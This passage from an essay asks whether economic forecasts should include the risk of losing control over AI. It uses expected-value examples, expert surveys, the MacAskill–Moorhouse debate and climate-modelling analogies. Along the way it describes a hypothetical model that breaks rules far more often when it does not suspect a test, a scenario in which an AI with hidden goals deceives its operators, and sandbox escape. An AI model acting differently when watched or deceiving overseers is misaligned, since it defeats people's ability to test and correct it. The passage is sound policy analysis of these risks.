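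In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues give a reason to hope that such corrections carry over to new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. But when they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved while its results on separate audits did not. A good score therefore doesn't show whether a model behaves better in general or has only learned the test.

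The problem is worse when models suspect they are being tested. In one of the UK institute's alignment evaluations, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation. An imaginary model might break the rules in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 30 percent when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of test cases, testers would measure a rate of about 2.2 percent. If it suspected a test in only 10 percent of real tasks, it would break the rules in about 27 percent of real tasks. A model that broke the rules 2.2 percent of the time in both tests and real tasks would get the same test result. The Mythos figures don't show that it behaves like the imaginary model, but a low rate in testing can't rule that out.

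The combined evidence refutes the assumption that present AI agents always stay within their instructions. It also counts against the view that developers can do nothing about agents that stray. But it is much weaker evidence about whether pessimists or optimists are right in the long run, because both expected something like it. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between the two views. If this summer's incidents were 80 percent likely on the pessimists' view and 50 percent likely on the optimists', they raise the pessimists' chance of being right to about 62 percent. If the improvement in Mythos 5.2 was 50 percent likely on the pessimists' view and 70 percent likely on the optimists', it lowers that chance to about 53 percent.

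Everyone has to extrapolate about systems stronger than today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is too little evidence to determine whether and how current capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control. The Government Office for Science suggests that misalignment may be manageable in human-level systems but becomes critical in systems that can outsmart people. Tests on 2026 models cannot settle whether a safeguard that works on systems below that level will also work on systems above it.

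### Leaving out what nobody can settle

Some authors infer from this that economists should leave loss of control out of their forecasts, because including it means relying on someone's contested opinion. If a finance ministry published its own probability of an AI takeover, it would have to keep defending that number, and few people would read its revenue projections.

The argument works well for a study that makes human control a domain assumption in Musgrave's sense, which limits its findings to cases where AI stays under control. Aguirre and Narayanan could both accept the study's figures and still disagree about how often that condition will hold. Low consensus is a good reason to prefer such an assumption to a claim that the risk of losing control is negligible.

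Disagreement about alignment difficulty is a much weaker reason to omit loss of control than to avoid giving it a probability, because a report can include a possibility without estimating how likely it is. The Government Office for Science, for example, varies human control over AI across its scenarios but explicitly leaves their likelihood out of scope.

Authors also don't leave out other questions just because experts disagree about them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when LEAP's experts expect AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median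 forecast was a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Korinek and colleagues respond to the uncertainty with three scenarios, rather than leaving AI capability out of their economic projections.

The lack of measurements for the chance of losing control is a fair reason for a foresight exercise not to give a precise percentage, but it doesn't explain why the exercise should leave out every scenario in which control fails. Researchers can measure capability by timing how long a task takes a skilled person and checking whether an AI system completes it, but they have no comparable data series for loss of control.

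Still, a scenario in which people lose control of AI has to explain how that happens, and the explanation can import a contested view. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, the leading AI system has picked up hidden goals during training, deceives its operators and controls critical infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan object to treating rogue agents as inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and defend against each. They might reasonably complain that the scenario assumes the opposing view. An author can reduce this problem by varying the cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, which requires no deception by the AI.

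### Treating disagreement as a critical uncertainty

Other authors infer the opposite. They argue that if experts disagree this much, nobody may call loss of control negligible, and every serious foresight exercise has to treat controllability as a critical uncertainty.

A projection can treat loss of control as negligible only if the risk has a low upper limit, and expert opinion no longer provides one for the coming decades. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of losing control during the projection period at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. To treat the risk as below 1 percent, an author has to give the second group's estimate less than about 5 percent of the weight. The author can defend that choice, but needs to argue why the second group is wrong, not just point out that most experts belong to the first.

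The pessimists are also hard to dismiss as a fringe. In a statement reproduced by Import AI, signatories including chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Some of them may have commercial reasons to emphasise their products' power. But Kapoor and Narayanan, who have no such product to sell and reject much of the case for catastrophe, also want urgent action to prevent loss-of-control incidents.

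A critical uncertainty has to matter for the question at hand, so the inference goes too far when it treats disagreement as sufficient. Experts can differ by a factor of thirty about a risk that is too small to matter on either estimate. If one expert puts the probability of a recoverable loss of control at 0.01 percent and another at 0.3 percent, and such a loss would raise unemployment by ten percentage points, even the higher estimate adds only 0.03 points to expected unemployment.

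The Government Office for Science did choose to vary control, and it scores each of its scenarios from 1 to 5 on several scales. The security score covers malicious use as well as whether AI remains controllable and acts as intended.

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 |
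| Take-Off | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios in the first two rows have the same capability score but different security scores, so a policy team can compare them to see what weaker security adds. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that are far from superhuman, and some of these systems cause service outages. The team can't make the same comparison at the top of the scale, because the only scenario with the highest capability also has the lowest security. Readers of Take-Off can't tell how much of its mass unemployment and recklessness by states would remain if people had kept control. Finding out would take a sixth scenario, with a capability score of 5 and a security score of perhaps 4. Some experts would call such a future implausible and others would expect it, which is a reason to write the scenario.

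### How horizon and capability change the answer

Hubinger judges that today's models are low-risk and that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10 percent. These judgements are consistent because they apply to different systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also limited the claims in their 2025 essay, declining to describe the world beyond the period it covered because they rejected a sudden take-off in AI capability. Experts who disagree sharply about 2045 may therefore agree about next year, and a projection that stops next year doesn't need to resolve their disagreement.

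But the length of the period matters less than what AI can do during it. In an invented example, an optimist puts the chance of losing control at 0.01 percent a year, however capable AI becomes. A pessimist puts it at 0.1 percent a year while AI is less capable than human experts and 3 percent a year once it matches them.

| Period of the exercise | Assumed capability | Optimist | Pessimist | Average of the two |
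|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | Below expert level throughout | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2027–2029 | Expert level from 2028 | 0.03% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 2027–2045 | Below expert level throughout | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 2027–2045 | Expert level from 2036 | 0.2% | 26.9% | 13.6% |

The three-year exercise with expert-level AI has a higher average risk than the 19-year exercise without it. In the first row, an author could defend the assumption that the risk is negligible to both experts for many purposes. In the last row, the author would have to reject the pessimist's view almost entirely to make the same assumption.

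An author who assumes high capability therefore can't use a low risk estimate that averages over all futures. LEAP's 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 includes futures in which AGI never arrives. Multiplying the 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 by the 50 percent chance that, if it arrives by then, it arrives by 2050 gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. If all the risk came from futures with AGI by 2050, the chance of catastrophe in them would be 2 percent divided by 0.4, or 5 percent. If AGI made no difference to the risk, that chance would still be 2 percent.

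The panel's figures are consistent with the second possibility. A risk of 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050 works out to a little under 0.1 percent a year both before and after 2030, even though the panel expects far more capable systems in the later period. Perhaps the experts expect safeguards to improve about as fast as AI does. However, the figures summarise many people's answers, so they may not reflect any one panellist's view.

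The correction is larger for Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work by 2030. If a forecaster gives that scenario a 5 percent chance, and all of the panel's 0.3 percent risk by 2030 comes from it, the chance of catastrophe within the scenario is 6 percent. An author can't call loss of control negligible in that scenario just because 2030 is close. That argument is much more convincing for the modest scenario, which also ends in 2030.

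An author who limits an exercise to the period in which control seems safe should also define that limit by AI capability, and give a date only as a guide. In April 2026, LEAP's experts began forecasting the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result was then 1.5 hours, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to reach the same reliability on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

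Task length is only a rough guide to danger, since a system can be excellent at programming and poor at evading oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking abilities more directly tied to loss of control, such as copying itself without help and resisting shutdown. A labour ministry could state that its projection applies until independent testers find that an AI system can reliably do either outside a laboratory. If that happens in 2028, the ministry should revise its figures for 2029, whatever end date the projection gives.

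## Whether the omission would change the decision

A labour ministry may not need to settle how likely loss of control over AI is. If its officials would pick the same retraining scheme whether the chance was 0.1 percent or 20 percent, a study that leaves out loss of control will be just as useful to them. An omission is harmless if it doesn't change how the reader would rank the options, so an author has to know what those options are to apply this test.

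### The break-even probability

Suppose a government is choosing between two ways to introduce very capable AI agents. Under rapid deployment, firms and public agencies may use each new system as soon as it is ready. Under staged deployment, a few of them try each system for a year first. This delays the benefits, but fewer agents are running if people lose control of them. The values below are invented, and 0 stands for not deploying the systems.

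| | Control holds | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid deployment | 10 | −100 |
| Staged deployment | 7 | −20 |

An exercise that assumes control uses only the first column, where rapid deployment scores 3 higher. If both columns count and *p* is the chance that control fails, rapid deployment has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. Staged deployment has an expected value of 7(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 7 − 27*p*. The two are equal when 83*p* = 3, so the break-even probability is 3/83, or about 3.6 percent. The 83 is the sum of the 3 that the government gains by moving fast if control holds and the extra 80 it loses by moving fast if control fails.

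Officials who disagree about *p* may still choose the same policy. One who puts it at 0.1 percent and another who puts it at 2 percent will both choose rapid deployment, because both estimates are below the 3.6 percent threshold. But expert estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe fall on both sides of that threshold, so this government can't safely leave the question out. If it averages the views of two groups of experts, one at 0.1 percent and one at 20 percent, rapid deployment is the better choice only if the second group gets less than about 18 percent of the weight.

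The government could also deploy nothing. Staged deployment is worth more than that only while 7 − 27*p* is positive, which means up to about 26 percent. At a 50 percent chance of failure, a study that compared only the two kinds of deployment would rank them correctly and still recommend a policy worth −6.5. (Deploying nothing is worth 0 only if other countries hold back too. If they don't, the government bears some of the risk anyway.)

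The break-even probability also depends heavily on how bad a failure would be.

| Value of rapid deployment if control fails | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| −30 | 23% |
| −100 | 3.6% |
| −1,000 | 0.3% |

Two officials who both put the chance of failure at 1 percent can therefore disagree about the policy, because one imagines a costly accident and the other extinction. A risk-averse government would have a lower threshold in every row.

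### A choice that loss of control leaves alone

Now suppose the labour ministry is choosing between two retraining schemes, worth 5 and 3 if control holds and nothing if it fails. If *p* is the probability that control fails, their expected values are 5(1 − *p*) and 3(1 − *p*). At a 50 percent chance of failure, the first scheme is worth 2.5 and the second 1.5. The first is better at any probability below 100 percent, so the ministry can assume control without taking a view on how hard alignment is.

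The zeros in this example fit a failure so complete that no clerks or ministries are left. A milder failure could change the ranking. Suppose the second scheme teaches clerks to work without AI, and firms have to switch off their agents for a year. If the second scheme is then worth 10 and the first is still worth nothing, the first is better only when 5(1 − *p*) exceeds 3(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, which requires *p* to be below about 17 percent. So the ministry can ignore extinction when it compares the schemes, but not a year without working agents. An author who drops the whole subject to avoid speculating about extinction also leaves out the milder failure that the ministry needs to consider.

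The example also ignores costs. If each scheme costs 2.5 and the ministry pays in advance, the first scheme still beats the second whatever the chance of failure, but it is worth its price only if that chance is below 50 percent. The ministry can then safely assume that AI stays under control when choosing between the schemes, but not when deciding whether to fund one at all.

### When the policy changes the risk

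The deployment example gave both policies the same chance of failure. At 3 percent for each, rapid deployment scores 6.70 and staged deployment 6.19, so an exercise that assumed control would have led to the right choice. But governments stage a deployment largely to find faults before they spread. If staging cuts the chance of failure to 0.5 percent while rapid deployment stays at 3 percent, staged deployment scores higher, at 6.87 to 6.70.

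With these values, staging is worth the delay only if it cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1.1 percent or less. If rapid deployment carries a risk below 2.7 percent, it is the better choice even if staging removes all risk. Above 3.6 percent, staging is better even if it makes failure no less likely, because it limits the damage. Staging could still be worse if it raised the risk, for example by letting a less careful rival get ahead.

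A policy's effect on the risk of failure matters more if failure is equally bad under either policy. Suppose failure is worth −100 under both rapid and staged deployment. If both also carry the same risk, rapid deployment is always better, because staging only adds delay. But if rapid deployment carries a 10 percent risk, staging is better once it cuts the risk below about 7.5 percent. An author who adds a loss-of-control scenario but gives it the same probability under every policy can therefore reach the same wrong answer as one who left it out.

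An author should also check the ranking over the whole range of estimates that further research could plausibly support, not just at a single best guess. If the chance of losing control is 3 percent under both policies, rapid deployment ranks first whether or not the analysis includes control, but learning more about control could still change the decision. A government that could find out in advance whether control would hold would choose rapid deployment in the 97 percent of cases where it holds and staged deployment in the rest, for an expected value of 9.7 − 0.6, or 9.1. That is 2.4 more than it gets by deploying rapidly without knowing. No real study could provide such certainty, but a partial answer would also have some value.

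### The case for studying other challenges

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, think loss of control matters so much that other questions about AI can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this an "all or nothing" view. On that view, either developers fail to align AI and people lose power for good, or developers succeed and AI solves the remaining problems.

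The two philosophers argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate the pace by imagining the past sped up tenfold, with three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and a Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. People would not think faster and parliaments would not meet more often, yet governments would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions about matters such as new weapons, armies of loyal robots, property in space and the rights of digital minds.

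The paper calls such developments grand challenges. It measures them against the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of that difference. This is a version of the decision test, and AI takeover is only one of the challenges that pass it.

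The authors agree that some work can wait for aligned superintelligence. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if an AI system will soon do it much better. But other problems could arrive before superintelligence can help. A politician could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and a later superintelligence could hardly restore democracy if that politician controlled it. The paper argues that this danger probably comes before AI takeover, since AI could take over more easily with help from people who already have power.

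Some opportunities also disappear, such as a deal between the US and China to share the world's future resources. While neither country knows which of them will lead in AI, both might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of those resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give AI takeover about a page. They list it first among the challenges, acknowledge reasonable arguments that it is the default outcome without concerted efforts to prevent it, and say there is no widely accepted solution. They then say they won't discuss the risk in depth because others already have, and refer readers to that work. So they disclose the omission, and their reason for it concerns where extra research would help. It doesn't imply that takeover is unlikely. MacAskill said much the same on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a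 careers organisation, where he described looking for neglected challenges roughly as important as AI takeover.

This division of labour works less well when the challenges affect one another. The paper's example is merging all work on AGI into a single project, which could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but could also make it easier for a few people to seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several competing projects carry a 10 percent chance of AI takeover and a 5 percent chance of human takeover, while a single project carries a 6 percent chance of AI takeover and an 8 percent chance of human takeover. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the single project is slightly safer, with a total risk of 14 percent instead of 15. An analyst who assumed that AI stays under control would compare only the 8 percent with the 5 and recommend competing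 projects. Someone who considered only AI takeover would correctly choose the single project, but would think its advantage was four percentage points instead of one.

### Greg Colbourn's objection

finm, MacAskill and Forethought (2025) announced the paper under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum (finm is Moorhouse's username, and Forethought is the authors' research organisation). A week later a reader, Greg Colbourn, objected that the paper rests on the assumption that people can align or control superintelligence. Colbourn knew of no sound argument for this and saw good arguments that it is impossible. The other challenges mostly arise only if people stay in control, so in Colbourn's view takeover outweighs them all, and the practical answer is a global moratorium on superintelligence.

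Moorhouse agreed that anyone who thinks takeover overwhelmingly likely should concentrate on preventing it, but denied that "failure here would ruin everything else" implies "work only on this". A car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the preparations, yet no couple spends nearly the whole wedding budget on car safety. It also matters how likely the disaster is and how much the money would reduce that risk.

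Moorhouse then compared two people who put the chance of takeover at 60 percent and 1 percent. If extra work on takeover and extra work on other challenges are equally tractable and equally neglected, work on takeover matters in proportion to the chance of takeover, and work on the other challenges matters in proportion to the chance of avoiding it. The first person therefore thinks work on takeover is 60 times as important as the second person does, and work on the other challenges 40/99, or about 0.4 times, as important. So two people who disagree enormously about the chance of takeover may disagree much less about the value of studying anything else.

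Colbourn answered that car crashes are a poor comparison because they are unlikely. In Colbourn's version, one of the couple is about to join a Mars mission that half the engineers on the guest list expect to be a death trap, so spending the entire wedding budget on stopping it would be justified. Colbourn put the chance of takeover at about 90 percent if someone builds superintelligence. With that figure, Moorhouse's factors become 90 and about 0.1.

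They also disagreed about who has to justify the assumption of control. Moorhouse thought people could reasonably doubt a prediction without being able to describe the alternative. Critics of the 1970s forecasts of overpopulation, for example, couldn't say in detail which inventions would prevent a collapse. Colbourn replied that those critics at least had sound theoretical arguments, which optimists about superintelligence lack. Moorhouse thought it far from obvious which side's arguments were unsound. In a later reply, Moorhouse described the paper as conditional. Moorhouse was not fully confident that people can align superintelligence, but thought it more likely than not that they would avoid a complete takeover.

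The factors of 60 and 0.4 compare two people's views of the same work, so they don't show how either person should divide a budget. To compare two uses of a budget, suppose a grant for work on takeover reduces the probability of takeover by 1 percent of its current value, and a grant of the same size for other work somewhat improves the futures in which people keep control.

| Chance of takeover before the grant | Chance after the grant | How much better the other grant must make futures with control to match it |
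|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 59.4% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 9% |

In the last row, the chance of keeping control rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, a relative increase of 9 percent. Even at Colbourn's odds, other work could be a better use of money if it were much more effective. Colbourn's strongest reply was that the only way to avoid takeover is to stop building superintelligence, which would make the other work redundant. Moorhouse said this "makes sense".

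Colbourn's reply defeats the case for preparing for challenges that follow from superintelligence, if its premise is true. It doesn't apply to earlier challenges, such as a coup aided by weaker AI, which a ban on superintelligence would not prevent.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) later expressed the general argument as a formula, multiplying the chance that we survive this century without a near-total loss of value by the expected value of the future if we survive in that sense. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes an example in which the chance of survival is 80 percent and the future is worth 10 percent of the best feasible one, giving a product of 8 percent. Removing every risk to survival would raise the product by 2 points, to 10 percent. Making the surviving future as good as feasible would raise it by 72 points, to 80 percent, which is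 36 times the gain.

With a 10 percent chance of survival instead, solving either problem completely would add nine points. By this formula, even a pessimist has a reason to care about what happens if people keep control. But the formula only measures how much is at stake, and nobody knows how to make the future ten times better. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* acknowledges that the tractability of this work is much less clear than its importance.

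### Planning for the worlds where a choice matters

Someone who thinks AI has only a 5 percent chance of staying under human control may still be right to plan as if it will. To compare two options, a planner can multiply the difference in how well they do in each possible world by that world's probability, then add up the results. Worlds in which the options do equally well add nothing to the total. In the simple retraining example, this is true of every world where control fails, so the ministry can leave those worlds out even if it expects control to fail.

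A related argument comes from people who think disaster is likely. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will almost certainly lose by playing safe, so they should work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them will come. Suppose one of the 20 cards left in the deck would help, the next draw is the last chance, and the card only helps a player who makes a risky move. The risky move wins 5 percent of the time and the safe one never does, so the player should take the risk. But the player shouldn't assume the card will come when predicting the result, because a $100 bet on winning at even odds would lose $90 on average.

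Ladish was responding to "Death with Dignity" (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to align AI. Yudkowsky thinks humanity will almost certainly fail to align it. In the essay, he describes someone who reasons that everyone dies unless a particular scheme works, so they may as well assume it will. He warns that this person has stopped planning for the real world.

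One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they find a fact that would doom the plan, they assume it away on the same grounds, usually without keeping count. The chance that all the assumptions hold then falls quickly, as it did with Kulveit's ten. Yudkowsky would allow a person at most one such assumption in a lifetime.

Yudkowsky also expects a world that survives to be one where people faced their situation honestly and had the resources to use luck that nobody had predicted. If he is right, betting everything on a predicted piece of luck can leave people unable to use the luck that does arrive. Suppose a drastic plan has a 10 percent chance of working and ruins every other way of keeping control, while a cautious policy leaves a 15 percent chance that something unforeseen will help. A planner who counts only the solutions they can name will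 compare 10 percent with zero and choose the drastic plan.

Commenters on Ladish's essay made the same point about the card game. Nobody can list all the ways people might keep control of AI, as a Magic player can list the cards that would help. Ladish accepts that you have to find a real out before you can play to it, and warns against "comfortable improbabilities". Ladish distinguishes assuming something because it is convenient from working on something that has to succeed if people are to survive. A researcher can reasonably work on one necessary part of a solution even if the other parts will probably not be ready in time.

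Planners can mistake an assumption their plan needs for one that is likely to be true. In *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope*, a workshop organiser describes asking three junior alignment researchers to solve levels of a puzzle game, Baba Is You, by writing a complete plan before making a move. Each researcher decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70 percent. All nine of their predictions were wrong. If the probabilities had been accurate and the predictions independent, this would happen less than once in 30,000 tries.

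Three people playing a game designed to mislead them are weak evidence about policy planning, and a later group that included more experienced people did better. Still, the researchers made the faulty inference aloud, saying that something was probably true because their plan needed it to be. Someone writing a foresight report can make the same mistake by starting from "our figures mean nothing if people lose control" and then presenting those figures as the expected future.

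### Which decisions each argument fits

Planning only for worlds where people keep control of AI makes sense for choices that would have no consequences if they lost it. An example is deciding how to divide the revenue from a future tax on AI, as long as the division costs the same either way and doesn't affect whether people keep control.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument suits people deciding what to study next. A foundation with one more grant can reasonably spend it on research into automated armies, because many researchers already work on takeover and few on this. The argument is less reliable for deciding how fast AI should develop. For example, the paper suggests starting rapid progress earlier to make it more manageable, since improving algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later. Colbourn called this reckless, since nobody knows at what point AI systems will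 start to improve themselves. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it accidentally brought such a process forward or made it more likely. The value of the suggestion depends on the takeover risk that the paper sets aside, so nobody should adopt it without first studying that risk.

Ladish's approach suits a safety researcher choosing among long shots, who risks little more than their own time. It suits a government much less when the choice can't be reversed, as would be the case if ministers closed off cooperation with other countries to gain a lead they might never use well.

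Yudkowsky's warning applies most directly to commitments that people have to honour whether or not their assumptions come true. Suppose a finance ministry can borrow against the tax revenue it expects from AI. It gains 20 if the revenue arrives and loses 60 if it doesn't, so borrowing makes sense only if the chance of disappointment is below 25 percent. The ministry sees an 80 percent chance that AI stays under human control. If it does, there is a 90 percent chance that AI progress is fast enough, and if it is, a 90 percent chance that the government can collect the tax. An official who checks these assumptions one at a time finds that none has more than a 20 percent chance of failing, and approves the loan. But the chance that all three hold is only 65 percent, which leaves a 35 percent chance that the ministry will have to repay the debt without the revenue.

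## Leaving loss of control to another agency

A finance ministry that wants to borrow against future AI revenue needs to know how likely AI is to stay under human control. Most of its economists would rather leave that estimate to professional AI testers than make it themselves, so that they can focus on forecasting tax receipts.

### The case for dividing the work

Parliament gives a labour ministry money to forecast vacancies and train workers, and the minister has to answer for both. A ministry that spent half the money on studying alignment would neglect its own job and probably do another agency's badly. The UK government founded the AI Economics Institute in June 2026 to study how AI affects jobs, productivity and growth. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), it should concentrate on work where it has a comparative advantage and avoid duplicating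 what others can do equally well. It has enough to study in its own field, since the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) found in January that the available evidence didn't yet answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

Economists also lack the skills and access to judge whether a model would get past its monitors. That requires building tests and running them on systems that may not be public yet. A labour economist who had to supply a probability would most likely copy one from a survey, without noticing that the survey question was about deaths, not loss of control.

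Some of the evidence is also secret. The AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. A detailed account of how an agent escaped from a sandbox could help others repeat it. A labour forecast must be public because colleges and employers plan with it, and they couldn't check a forecast that depended on secret tests.

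Sharing one assessment of AI control would also save work. Suppose a government publishes 20 economic projections a year, and a decent assessment takes a specialist six months. A separate assessment for each projection would keep ten specialists busy all year, while a single shared one could be four times as thorough and need only two. Separate assessments would disagree with one another as well. If the retraining forecast assumed a 1 percent chance of losing control and the pensions forecast assumed 15 percent, a minister comparing them couldn't tell how much of the difference came from economics.

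Someone who expects loss of control can still accept this argument, and has even more reason to want the best-qualified people working on the problem. But the argument assumes that those people exist, that they study what the economists leave out, and that a minister sees both sets of results before deciding.

### Who does what in Britain and the EU

Until July 2026, one British ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, both housed the AI Security Institute and ran the AI Economics Institute jointly with the Treasury. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, broke the department up. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office leads on overall strategy and on using AI for growth.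 The fact sheet doesn't mention the AI Economics Institute, which was then six weeks old.

The UK government's research plan for its AI Economics Institute, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), covers productivity, wages, market concentration, trade and public finances. It includes a priority question about the main risks to which the UK is exposed, and gives as examples dependence on computing power, energy, talent and global supply chains, but not loss of control. A plan that leaves loss of control to another agency should look like this on paper. Under the plan, the institute also builds its scenarios with the Government Office for Science, the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England.

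The EU gives more of the work to companies. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The AI Office, part of the European Commission's digital department, enforces this requirement. The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The Commission's employment department deals with jobs, and its economics department publishes growth forecasts.

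| | Loss of control | Jobs and growth | Where the two can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office | AI Economics Institute, founded by the Treasury and the former science department | AI Taskforce; a new cabinet committee on AI |
| EU | Developers, supervised by the AI Office | The Commission's employment and economics departments | The commissioners, who decide jointly |

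Under the European system, developers assess their own models one at a time, so an economist won't find out from a safety report on a 2026 model whether people could control the AI of 2035, when it might do half of all office work. The British institute has more freedom to look ahead, and its directors did so in November 2026 in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. They "remain highly uncertain", but believe that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable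 systems.

A British economist can truthfully write that the AI Security Institute is responsible for studying loss of control, but this doesn't support the assumption that control will hold, because the institute's own directors don't vouch for that assumption.

### How climate research divides a similar problem

Climate researchers have divided their work this way for much longer. Economic growth produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming may reduce growth. They split up the modeling because a single team could hardly do all of it well.

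The first step is a set of five accounts of how societies might develop until 2100, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). In SSP1, the world economy grows fairly fast and moves quickly to renewable energy. In SSP3, population grows a lot, schooling improves slowly and economies do poorly. SSP2 lies between the two. Modelling teams have turned each account into figures for population and GDP. The GDP figures leave out climate policy and damage from climate change because they serve as a reference case for climate analysis, as Leimbach (2016) explains for one team's projections.

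Other teams then feed these figures into models of energy use and farming, which produce emissions estimates. Climate modellers use the emissions to project temperatures and rainfall, and impact researchers work out how these affect harvests, rivers and health. If the growth figures already included climate damage, the impact researchers would count it twice. Suppose a country's output would be 100 without warming, and warming costs a tenth of it. Impact researchers who start from 100 get the right answer, 90. If the growth team had already subtracted the tenth, the impact researchers would start from 90, subtract another tenth and get 81.

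The disadvantage is that nothing at the end of the chain affects the beginning, so in a pathway with severe warming, the economy keeps growing and emitting as if the weather had stayed the same.

### Testing the omission

In *Implications of climate change impacts for emission and land use scenario development*, Tebaldi, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters, using the Global Change Analysis Model, which represents energy, water, farming and the economy in 32 world regions.

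They first ran the model with the middle pathway, SSP2, and no policies to cut emissions. Using a simple climate model, they estimated that the resulting emissions would cause global warming of 3.27 °C by the end of the century, or 3.83 °C if the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide. They then produced detailed weather data for both cases by imitating two large climate models, which gave four possible climates. From these they calculated the effects on water supply, hydropower, crop yields, farm workers' productivity in the heat, and the energy buildings need for heating and cooling. They then ran the first model again with these five effects included and compared the results.

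| Result | Largest change from including the effects |
|---|---|
| Global warming by 2100 | Less than 0.1 °C more |
| Global carbon dioxide emissions | Slightly over 1% more |
| World GDP by 2100 | About 1% |
| Electricity cost in 2100 | Less than 4% more in every region |
| Wheat price in 2100 | Up to 30% more in some regions |
| Maize, rice and vegetable prices in 2100 | Up to 50–60% more in some regions |

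Earlier research had found that a difference of 0.1 °C shifts temperatures beyond natural variability on less than a tenth of the world's land. Tebaldi and colleagues therefore concluded that their results didn't support building these effects into emission scenarios. Some of the effects cancelled out globally. For example, people used more energy for cooling but less for heating.

The same omission would be a serious mistake for someone planning food aid. It would also mislead an official in the Amazon region, where lower rivers reduced hydropower and the switch to other fuels raised emissions from energy and industry by about 10 percent. An omission that barely changes the total can still greatly affect particular people, so a finding that it is harmless applies only to the use tested.

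The paper acknowledges other limits of the test. It used one model and left out wildfires, rising seas and most damage from extreme weather. It counted lost productivity from heat only among farm workers, though heat also affects builders. Models of this type also tend to give GDP losses at the low end of published estimates. Some higher estimates, which are contested, would allow a much stronger feedback.

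*Climate Impacts in Scenarios*, a companion paper by Tebaldi, O'Neill and Byers, shows that the effect of climate damage on projected emissions could depend heavily on the type of model. In models that subtract the damage directly from GDP, emissions appear to change enough to affect the climate noticeably. Leaving the damage out could cause errors in either direction. The most polluting scenarios may overstate emissions, because heavy damage would shrink the economy that produces them, while the cleanest may understate emissions, because they rely on forests that fire and drought could destroy.

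The paper calls for the main modelling teams to run a joint comparison. Every team would first apply the same estimates of GDP damage to its own scenarios. The teams would take on the harder task, letting damage and emissions influence each other year by year, only if emissions changed significantly. They would also keep producing scenarios without climate damage so that researchers could compare the two sets.

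### What nobody was supposed to add back

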